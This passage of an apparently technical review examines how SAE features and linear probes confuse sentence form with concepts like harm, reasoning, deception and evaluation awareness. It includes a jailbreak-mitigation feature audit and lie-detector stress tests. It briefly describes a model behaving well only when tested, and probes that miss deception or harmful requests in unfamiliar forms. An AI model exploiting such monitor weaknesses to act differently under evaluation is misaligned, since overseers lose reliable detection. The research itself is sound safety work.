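The SAE reconstructs the model's activations from the states and learns a separate value of $\lambda$ for each feature during training. With $\lambda = 0$, the feature has no memory. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the state halves about seven tokens after the feature last fired, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ it takes about 69 tokens. Training favours a high value only if remembering the feature helps reconstruct later activations.

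Most features learned a short memory (fast features), and a small tail learned a long one (slow features). This split is not a clear measure of the syntactic share, because the grammatical pattern does not fit the assumption that fast features are syntactic. Relative to how common each kind of word is, the fastest features fired more often on nouns, and the slowest fired more often on punctuation and conjunctions. Some fast features respond to compact grammatical patterns, but others respond to letters or word fragments. Slow features may fire at punctuation because models tend to gather information about the preceding text there, so a feature that fires on a comma can still carry information about the paragraph's topic. A probe using the slowest features identified the subject of an exam question almost as well as one using features chosen with the help of the answers.

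No natural boundary separates fast features from slow ones, either. The researchers defined slow features as the top 1% and fast ones as the bottom 50%, and they say the learned values vary continuously.

Another of their experiments addresses whether standard SAEs miss long-range information that the model has. After a standard feature fired, later residual-stream vectors kept pointing partly in its direction. This signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in control texts made by joining sentences from different documents, so it depended on the wider context. Past feature activations also helped reconstruct later vectors in ordinary documents, but not when they came from the control texts. The model therefore carries persistent information that a standard SAE's features leave out because the SAE treats each token separately.

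### One language model, several dictionaries

*Beyond Token Scale* provides the most direct comparison of training methods. It trained several kinds of SAE on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, using the same billion tokens of text and the same dictionary size of 65,536. It then drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and applied its strict test for a high-level concept, which excludes anything that a surface rule could explain.

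| What the SAE reconstructs | Features that pass |
|---|---|
| Each token's vector (standard SAE) | 17.2% |
| Each token's vector, with the steadiness term (Temporal SAE) | 16.8% |
| The average vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens | 34.8% |

The margin of error for samples of this size is 2 to 3 percentage points, so the Temporal SAE did no better than the standard one, while averaging over chunks doubled the share. The Temporal SAE result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier probe results, because a probe can do well using a few excellent topic features that a random sample would mostly miss. The two papers also studied different models.

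However, chunk averaging also removes some grammatical information. In a chunk of 128 tokens, each token contributes less than 1% of the average, so one plural noun hardly affects it, while a topic that influences every token remains. The SAE therefore has less grammar to reconstruct, although the language model still has as much as before. These dictionaries have a much higher share of semantic features, but they would be worse for studying how the model chooses "are".

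None of these percentages gives a syntactic share, since the features that failed the test aren't all grammatical.

### Grammar with nothing else to find

Studies of artificial languages show how much the method matters even when there is little to learn besides grammar. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained very small models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a simple fragment of English. They found features for the depth of nested brackets and for each part of speech in the English fragment, but only with some training settings.

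To test a setting, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the output was grammatical. Without this replacement, more than 99% of the output was grammatical. The table gives the percentages for the English fragment, averaged over dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity.

| What the researchers normalised | SAE with a penalty on activation | SAE with a fixed number of active features |
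|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Input and decoder | 1.1% | 50.1% |
| Input only | 0.01% | 80.8% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.01% | 0.4% |

SAEs with a penalty on activation consistently failed to produce interpretable features. A count based on one of these SAEs would have found no parts of speech, even though the model writes almost perfectly grammatical sentences. Models and SAEs have changed a lot since 2024, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the differences.

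Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain part of this geometrically in *Projecting Assumptions*. An ordinary SAE feature fires when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, so it fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three parts of speech form clusters at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, one boundary can separate the cluster at 1 or the one at 3 from the rest, but not the one at 2. A feature that fires only near a chosen point could separate that one too. SAEs with a fixed number of active features rest on a different assumption, that every concept needs the same number of features.

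They tested four kinds of SAE on the same English fragment. The parts of speech formed clusters that differed in how many dimensions they occupied, and apparently in how easily a flat boundary could separate them. The best features in a new design based on distances identified the parts of speech perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, while the best features in two common designs with flat boundaries did so imperfectly. Whether a part of speech gets its own feature thus depends partly on the shape an SAE's features can take.

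### The size of the dictionary

The effect of a larger dictionary on the syntactic share is less clear. If a model has 500 features for grammatical distinctions and a larger SAE adds only features for finer topics, the share falls from 3.1% of 16,384 features to 0.8% of 65,536. But a larger SAE can also split the grammatical features, as with the plurals in Pythia-70M, which were divided by topic. Bhalla and colleagues searched a public dictionary of more than 32,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and listed dozens that fire on the word "the". These are token features, but a feature for determiners could split in the same way. The syntactic share stays the same if grammatical features split as fast as topic features, and rises if they split faster.

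Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested dictionaries of about 12,000 to 98,000 features for Pythia-160M. Their main comparison, between trained and random models, gave the same result at every size. They didn't sort the features into grammatical and semantic ones, so it is still unknown whether the syntactic share rises or falls as dictionaries grow.

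### A language model that has learned nothing

The main experiment in that paper keeps the training method the same and changes the model, the reverse of the usual comparison. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random models have learned nothing about grammar or meaning, but at the larger sizes, automatic labels for their features often scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. Labels scored near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random lookup vector.

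The features themselves differed between trained and random models. For each feature, the researchers measured the entropy of its activation over the vocabulary, which is higher when the activation is spread over more tokens. (Nonlocality is also an entropy, but it concerns which earlier positions influence a feature.) In trained models, this spread increased with depth as features became less tied to particular tokens. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth, and many features fired on only one or a few tokens.

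These token features can appear even in a random model, because the word "the" starts with the same embedding every time and some trace of it survives in later layers. An SAE can reconstruct part of the activations by giving "the" its own feature, which a labelling model can easily describe. Such a feature is therefore not evidence that the language model has learned any grammar, or that it is "just" a next-token predictor.

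A feature that fires on all plural nouns is harder to get without training, because it has to respond to thousands of different words in the same way. With fully random weights, the vectors for "keys" and "treaties" share nothing that marks them as plural. However, one of the random versions kept the trained lookup vectors, which contain a lot of information about parts of speech. An SAE could find a noun feature in that version even though every layer above the lookup vectors is random. A fair baseline for grammatical features would need to randomise the lookup vectors too.

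### The model, the dictionary or both

The share of features that are syntactic depends on both the language model and the SAE trained on it. The model limits what an SAE can find, since no training method can recover grammatical agreement from a model that hasn't learned it. The SAE determines how the model's information is divided into features, and so how many of them count as syntactic. In Qwen, changing only the training method doubled the share of high-level features. A statement such as "60% of Gemma's features are syntactic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the SAE.

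To separate the two influences, researchers would need to vary both in one experiment. They could train SAEs of several kinds and sizes on a trained model and on a fully random copy, then test each feature for grammar in the same way. Suppose 20% of features were syntactic in one SAE on the trained model and 8% in another, but only 1% were syntactic in either kind of SAE on the random copy. Nearly all the syntactic features would then depend on something the model had learned, but the share would also depend on the SAE, so neither 20% nor 8% would be the model's own share. If the first kind of SAE instead gave 15% on the random copy, most of the 20% could be a by-product of the method or a fault in the test.

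## How grammatical features are mistaken for safety-relevant ones

Syntactic features can dominate the results of a search even if they make up a small share of the dictionary. If 1% of a dictionary of 16,384 features is syntactic, it contains about 164 syntactic features, while a search for features related to harm typically keeps only the top 10, 25 or 100. How many of those are syntactic depends on how the researcher ranks the features.

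### Picking features with a contrast set

The usual method for finding a concept's features starts with a contrast set, which is two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without. The researcher runs both groups through the model and ranks every feature by how differently it activates on them. The ranking picks up any difference between the groups, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

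Suppose a contrast set consists of harmful and harmless requests. Commands make up 95% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, and the rest are questions. One feature fires on every command and nothing else. Another responds imperfectly to harm, firing on 60% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Fires on harmful | Fires on harmless | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
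| **Original contrast set** | | | | |
| Command feature | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 1.8 |
| Harm feature | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.5 |
| **Half of each group are commands** | | | | |
| Command feature | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 |
| Harm feature | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.5 |

The last column divides the difference by the typical spread within the groups, a common way to rank features:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

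Here $\bar{a}$ is a feature's average activation in a group, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. In this example, activation is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. On the original set, the command feature scores higher than the harm feature on both measures. When the two groups contain equal shares of commands, only the harm feature still distinguishes them.

If rewriting the texts is impractical, the researcher can compare harmful commands with harmless ones, and harmful questions with harmless ones. This needs a lot of data. For example, if only 50 of 1,000 harmful requests are questions, an estimate that the harm feature fires on 60% of those questions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

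Ranking features instead by the ratio of how often they fire on harmful requests to how often they fire on harmless ones can help, but not reliably. The harm feature fires 12 times as often on harmful requests, and the command feature only about three times as often, so the harm feature would rank first. But a feature for a stock phrase that appears in 10% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones would have a ratio of 20 and rank above both.

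A search for safety-relevant features can also return other kinds of features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares harmful and harmless replies to harmful prompts and examines the ten features that its method selects first. Four fire strongly on passages with safety-relevant content. The other six have no direct tie to such wording and seem to affect the surrounding conversation instead. These six aren't necessarily grammatical, but it would be wrong to call them "safety features".

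### Why a cue is easier to find than a concept

Even a well-designed contrast set can only find features that the dictionary contains. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty favours simple cues over the complex behaviour that accompanies them. Their example is reasoning. Written-out reasoning often contains the word "wait", which looks much the same every time, while the reasoning itself varies with the problem, the steps and the phrasing. They model the activation as

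$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for the cue and $g$ is spread randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has one entry for each direction and minimises the usual loss, the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity term with weight $\lambda$. The best solution moves every component towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that.

As an invented example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the behaviour are equally strong overall, and let $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the behaviour is spread over 100 directions, a typical component is about 0.1, and the penalty removes every component below 0.2. About 5% of the components remain, and together they keep roughly 1% of the behaviour's squared length.

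The argument depends on the concept being spread across many directions. If a model represented harm along one stable direction, the penalty would affect that direction just as it affects the cue. The argument is therefore more convincing for reasoning or deception, which take many forms, than for a narrow topic such as a particular poison. Ma and colleagues also hold the dictionary fixed, whereas a real SAE learns its directions during training. They present the theory as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of training.

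SAEs may also be biased toward frequent features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times as frequent as others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three kinds recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, even though each captured 71% of the variance. The recovered features were nearly all among the most frequent. In ordinary text, commands and plural nouns are far more common than descriptions of a specific danger. If real dictionaries have the same bias, a search for harm could return the command feature partly because the dictionary has no good harm feature. The percentages may not apply to real models, though, because the artificial features were random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions.

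### Testing supposed reasoning features

Ma and colleagues then tested whether features that look like reasoning features respond to reasoning or to its typical wording. They used six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard maths problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. The comparison texts came from a large general collection, mostly web pages. The researchers cut all the texts into 64-token pieces, took each feature's highest activation in each piece, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between the two sets of texts.

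In this contrast set, maths solutions differ from web pages in topic and style as well as in reasoning, so some of the 100 features could just represent maths. The general questions reduce that problem but don't remove the difference in style.

For the first test, they found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted a few into non-reasoning texts. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting them with the words that usually come before them. A feature that tracks reasoning should stay inactive, because a web page with "wait" added to it still contains no reasoning. They classified each feature by the largest rise in activation that any method produced. The table covers the 14 combinations for their three main models.

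| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Average number out of 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44 | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26 | 10–55 |

The headline failure rate of 45 to 90% includes candidates that were only weakly token-driven. If only large effects are counted, the rate is 23 to 66%. The weak class is the least certain, because taking the best of several insertion methods gives each feature several chances to cross the threshold. The classification is reproducible. When Lin and colleagues reran the procedure on one model, their four classes contained 46, 12, 21 and 21 features, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original.

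The second test covered up to 20 context-dependent features from each combination. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read each feature's strongest examples and guessed what activates it. Gemini then wrote texts that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts, changing their wording and style but not their meaning. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

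Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of "We are given" and "The problem asks". By the definitions used here, most of these features represent fixed phrases and style rather than syntax.

The score of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gemini searched deliberately for exceptions, and a feature can respond to a concept most of the time and still have six exceptions. It would help to run the same test on features with undisputed meanings, such as Paris or tennis. If those also failed nearly every time, the test would be too strict to be good evidence about reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features picked by contrast, and accept that a model could represent reasoning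 across many features.

### Defence features that fire at the first position

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) report an even stranger list of features in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They wanted features they could adjust to help a model refuse harmful requests placed inside a longer prompt designed to get past its safeguards. They compared the activations on each request alone with the activations on the same request inside such a prompt. The words being compared were therefore identical, a much closer match than in most contrast sets.

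For each feature, they took the average activation on the request alone and subtracted the average on the same words in the longer prompt. With $D_f$ for the set of these differences over all the pairs, they ranked the features that passed a significance test by

$$R_f = \frac{|\text{median}(D_f)|}{\text{std}(D_f)}$$

A feature's median change is zero unless the feature changes in about half of the pairs. A feature for weapons that fires on a tenth of the requests would therefore score zero, however well it detects weapons. Features that reflect what most of the requests have in common rank higher. Assogba and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and removed features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the template, but a formal feature that changes in 90% of pairs is still kept.

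The matching also left a difference in position, because a request on its own comes at the start of the text, while one inside a longer prompt usually comes later.

The top 25 features for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Their automatic labels include Java classes, health-conscious drinks and the German preposition "aus". All 25 were less active in the longer prompts, and 19 never fired there. On the plain requests, the average activations of these 19 all lie between 10.7 and 11.2. Averages this close are much more likely if a single strong signal activates all 19 features than if each responds to what its label describes. Many models have such a signal at the first position, and it may also have distorted the search for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B.

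In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published an audit of features selected in this way. They repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a close relative of the model in the original study, and again took 25 features. Of these, 21 fired almost only on the first token of the plain request. Their nonlocality is automatically zero because there is no earlier text for them to depend on. The other four responded to content. They then steered the model with each group separately and measured how many of 404 harmful requests it handled safely, both without any attack and under a type of attack not used in the selection.

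| What they steered with | Strength | Safe under the held-out attack | Safe on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 first-position features | 2.04 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| The 4 content features | 2.40 | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| A random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| A random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

The 21 first-position features account for all of the benefit. They did slightly better alone than the full set did, and the four content features did nothing useful. At the strength used for all 25 features, a random direction produced a 26-point improvement, compared with 38 points for the features. At the lower strength used for the first-position features, a random direction produced only 12 points, compared with 40 for those features. The first-position features therefore have a real effect, but it would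 look much larger without the random-direction controls.

Random steering may raise the safety score partly by damaging the model's answers, since an incoherent reply to a harmful request also counts as safe. In the original study, the strongest setting for Llama raised the safety score from 67.5 to 99.3 and cut the fluency score from 99.8 to zero. The audit's table has no fluency scores, so it doesn't show whether the model refused coherently or produced incoherent text.

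A feature for the first position can make a model safer. The method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at each token, whether or not the selected features are firing there, so its effect depends on the direction the features write, regardless of what makes them fire. The added vector may make the request look more like a standalone one, which the model already handles safely 96% of the time. Lin and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

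A feature can be useful for safety without representing anything about safety. Lin and colleagues distinguish what an intervention achieves from what the feature represents, and a steering experiment is evidence only of the first. Ma and colleagues make the same point about a feature for the word "wait". Amplifying it may lead a model to write "wait" more often and so recheck its work, even if the feature represents nothing about checking.

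Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues found in *Mood Matters* (2026) that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on a feature for grammatical mood, while models represent harm about equally well across grammatical forms.

### Checks on a candidate feature

A researcher can check a candidate feature by editing the texts that activate it. In the following invented example, a researcher is looking for a deception feature and has three candidates, each with an activation of 10 on the same sentence.

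| Text | Feature for the word "deceived" | Passive feature | Deception feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** The auditors were deceived about the loss | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Same form, no deception:** The auditors were informed about the loss | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Paraphrase in the same form:** The auditors were misled about the loss | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| **Paraphrase in another form:** She hid the loss from the auditors | 0 | 0 | 8 |
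| **Token insertion:** "deceived" added to a text about gardening | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **Shuffled words:** loss the about deceived were auditors the | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Most of these edits rule out only one of the other two candidates. The sentence about informing the auditors rules out the passive feature but not the feature for "deceived", while token insertion rules out the feature for "deceived" but not the passive feature. Only the paraphrase in another form rules out both, and only if it also avoids the original words.

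Lin and colleagues combine paraphrasing and shuffling into one score. With $z$ for the feature's activation, they first calculate how much of it survives an edit, relative to an unrelated text:

$$R(\text{edit}) = \frac{z_{\text{edit}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The score is the median of $R$ for paraphrases minus the median for shuffled texts. A positive score means the feature depends more on what the text says than on which words it contains.

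The type of paraphrase strongly affects the scores. If the activation on unrelated text is 0, a paraphrase in the same grammatical form gives the word feature a score of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, the deception feature 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the passive feature 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The passive feature scores highest because shuffling destroys grammar and this paraphrase preserves it. With a paraphrase in another form, the passive feature drops to −0.2 and the deception feature scores 0.3. A researcher who doesn't tell the paraphrasing model to change the grammar could therefore select grammatical features by mistake.

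Shuffling a text's words can also count unfairly against a semantic feature. Words such as "tumour", "biopsy" and "chemotherapy" convey the topic in any order, so a feature for cancer should keep firing when they are shuffled. The result shows whether a feature depends on word order, as a feature for who deceived whom does.

Token insertion also can't always distinguish a feature that responds to an idea from one that responds only to a token. Adding "wait" to a web page doesn't create any reasoning, but adding "murder" to a recipe does introduce the idea of murder, so a murder feature that fires on the altered recipe may be working correctly. To tell which kind of feature it is, the researcher would have to insert words such as "homicide" and "killing" that weren't used to select it.

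A feature can also fail the paraphrase test for reasons unrelated to form or meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used language models to write new texts with the same meaning as a feature's activating examples. Many features that seemed easy to interpret didn't fire on the new texts, even though human reviewers confirmed that these texts resembled the originals.

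Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trace part of this problem to SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations. In such an SAE, a feature can switch off because others have slightly overtaken it, even if its own signal has hardly changed. In GPT-2, features that were active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs stayed active under paraphrase only 59 to 65% of the time, depending on the SAE. Features active on at least half of inputs stayed active 96 to 99.8% of the time, but features that common would often be active on the paraphrase by chance. Activations closest to the cut-off disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

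Raising $K$, the number of active features, from 32 to 128 made the rarer features less reliable because it let in more weak activations near the cut-off. Their average survival rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. A feature for a specific danger is likely to be rare, so an on-or-off paraphrase test could reject it while passing a common grammatical feature. Researchers should look at the feature's score before the cut-off is applied and give most weight to examples where it originally fired strongly.

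A random baseline measures how much of a result would appear without any real connection to the concept. To get one, a researcher can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the texts and repeat the ranking. Suppose that each group has 200 texts and that 16,384 unrelated features each fire on a random half of them. The top-ranked feature would still fire about 20 percentage points more often on one group than on the other. Because this check only rules out chance, the command feature, with its real 65-point difference, would pass easily.

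The right baseline for steering and ablation is a set of random features or directions of the same strength, as in the audit. The set should be large because one random direction may do much better than another.

An SAE's dictionary can also be compared with a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some directions fixed at random values or kept close to random starting points. Feature labels in these SAEs scored 0.87 for accuracy, against 0.90 in ordinary SAEs. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 on tests of how well a few features detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on tests of editing the model's knowledge. So a convincing label on a "deception" feature is weak evidence that the SAE has found a part of the model that deals with deception.

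Some of these baselines are less random than they sound. In one, each writing direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector can meet that condition and still have a learned component with 60% of its length, which is enough to capture real structure.

### Searching for what one doesn't already know

The failures above all involve a researcher who wants the feature for a known concept, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. Their examples include finding out what makes people engage with news headlines and how the parties' speeches in the US Congress differ.

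In this kind of search, a feature for the form of a text can be the right answer. The features Peng and colleagues list for headlines include climate change and cats, but also direct requests and "how to" instructions. For speeches, they include phrases that emphasise negation. If headlines phrased as instructions get more clicks, that is a finding about readers, not a misreading of the feature.

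Bad labels also do less harm in discovery than in steering. If a search suggests that direct requests predict engagement, a researcher can have people or a language model mark the direct requests in new headlines, without using the SAE, and check whether those headlines attract more readers. If the feature's label was wrong, the marked headlines will probably do no better than the others, and the researcher can drop the idea. Successful steering doesn't expose a wrong label in this way, because the first-position features improved safety regardless of their labels.

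Peng and colleagues also suggest using SAEs to find spurious correlations in existing predictive models, such as those used in health care. Researchers can use the same approach to check a contrast set before using the set to look for harm. In the example at the start of this section, the top-ranked command feature detects harm poorly, but it accurately describes the data, since 95% of the harmful requests are commands, compared with 30% of the harmless ones. The researcher can balance the share of commands in the two groups and run the search again to find the next difference.

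## Probes that learn sentence form instead of the concept

A probe uses the model's activations directly, so nobody has to pick single features from a contrast set. But it still learns from labelled texts, so a probe for harm can end up detecting commands for the same reason a feature search can.

### How a linear probe finds a direction

For a text with activation vector $x$, a linear probe computes

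$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero. Training has to find the direction $w$. In logistic regression, each training step changes it by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, $p_i$ is the probability that the probe currently gives, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Texts with the concept pull $w$ towards their vectors, and the other texts push it away. Whatever differs between the two groups on average ends up in $w$, including grammar.

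As an invented example, suppose that each vector is

$$x = c\,v_c + 2g\,v_g + \text{noise}$$

where $c$ is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and $g$ is +1 for commands and −1 for questions. The directions $v_c$ and $v_g$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Grammar is thus twice as strong a signal as harm. If every harmful training text is a command and every harmless one a question, the best direction is $v_c + 2v_g$. Harmful commands then score 1 + 4 = 5 on average, with a spread of √5, and the probe gets 99% of such texts right. Harmful questions score 1 − 4 = −3, so it gets only 9% of texts right when the pairing is reversed. If harm and grammar were equally strong, it would get 50%.

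Probes are less prone to learning sentence form instead of the concept when the training data includes exceptions to the usual pattern, in which commands are harmful and questions are harmless. The table shows the effect of making this pattern less common in training.

| Training texts with the usual pairing | Accuracy on the usual pairing | Accuracy on the reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 9% |
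| 95% | 98% | 23% |
| 75% | 93% | 69% |
| 50% | 84% | 84% |

The weights come from linear discriminant analysis, which is similar to logistic regression. Only the last probe does not use grammar, and it scores worst on the usual pairing. A researcher who tests on data like the training data would therefore reject it and choose the probe that relies most on grammar.

### Evaluation awareness and exam format

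A researcher can test whether a real probe uses concept or form by trying all four combinations of the two. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when it is being tested, so several groups have tried to detect the ability with probes. Their evaluation prompts usually look like exam questions, while their ordinary prompts usually look like chat messages.

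Devbunova trained a standard probe on this usual contrast, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and prompts matched for length. Another language model rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems to produce ordinary requests in exam format. The evaluation prompts in casual format were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of prompt type and format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

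| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When context and format no longer matched, the standard probe was wrong nearly every time. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. Layout is a cruder kind of form than grammar, but the same experimental design would work for commands and questions.

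The second probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The opening line of a dialogue also gives little evidence of whether someone is running a test. Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any as evaluation. These prompts read like requests from users, so the result isn't clearly an error, but it gives no evidence that the second probe learned a general concept of being tested.

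### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Probes for malicious input show a similar failure. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on the last-token activations of seven models, using one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. The researchers then tested them on three new sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that some of the probes flagged as malicious. The harmless training prompts all came from Alpaca, a set of instructions.

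| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The last probe flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones, probably because the new sets reversed the pairing of harm and sentence form. Judging by its name, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are often commands, like the harmless instructions in Alpaca.

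Wang and colleagues tested the role of form more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes classified these harmless versions as benign only 8 to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o rephrased them in a different form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The Llama probe on AdvBench, for example, was 99.5% accurate on the original prompts, 20.6% on the harmless versions with the same grammar and 96.0% on the rephrased ones.

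These are three of the four combinations in a two-by-two design. The fourth is a harmful request rephrased in the same way. If the probe also classified those requests as benign, it would be relying almost entirely on form, but if it still flagged them, it must be using harm as well. The replacement also keeps the words "How to make a" along with the grammar, so a probe that had learned this phrase would give the same result as one that had learned the construction.

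The probes also respond to individual words. They raised false alarms 40 to 80% of the time on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored 84 to 100% on the familiar data, mostly above 95%, so high accuracy there doesn't require much understanding.

The models themselves can recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless sets. Klerings and colleagues also found that models represent harm about equally well across grammatical forms. The probes therefore fail mainly because of how they were trained.

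More varied training data makes the failure less severe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and left out one at a time for testing. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. For two small Qwen models, it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. These averages can hide poor results on individual datasets. When HarmBench was left out of training, the Llama probe caught only 43% of HarmBench requests.

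### Lie detectors and obedience

Many researchers train lie detectors on replies that a model gives after being told to be honest or deceptive. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that this happens, because its probes still distinguished the two instructions when the replies stated nothing that could be true or false.

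A probe can also score high on new data by learning sentence form instead of the concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the best deception probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on a new test set in which honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the system prompt differed, so the reply's words could not have helped it. On role-play scenarios, where the replies differed, the best score was 0.706.

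Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from the prompt more carefully. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each reply stayed with the prompt that produced it. In the second, the true and the false reply both followed the role-play prompt. In the third, the true reply broke an instruction that the false reply followed. For example, the prompt told the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for five probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

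| What the probe learned from | Each reply with its own prompt | Both replies after the role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
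| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes did worse than guessing once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The next two passed that test, probably because the prompts in their training data did not reveal which reply was true, but they failed badly when the true answer disobeyed an instruction. A probe that is robust to one kind of change can therefore still fail on another. Obedience is not a grammatical property, but it misled the probes in the same way.

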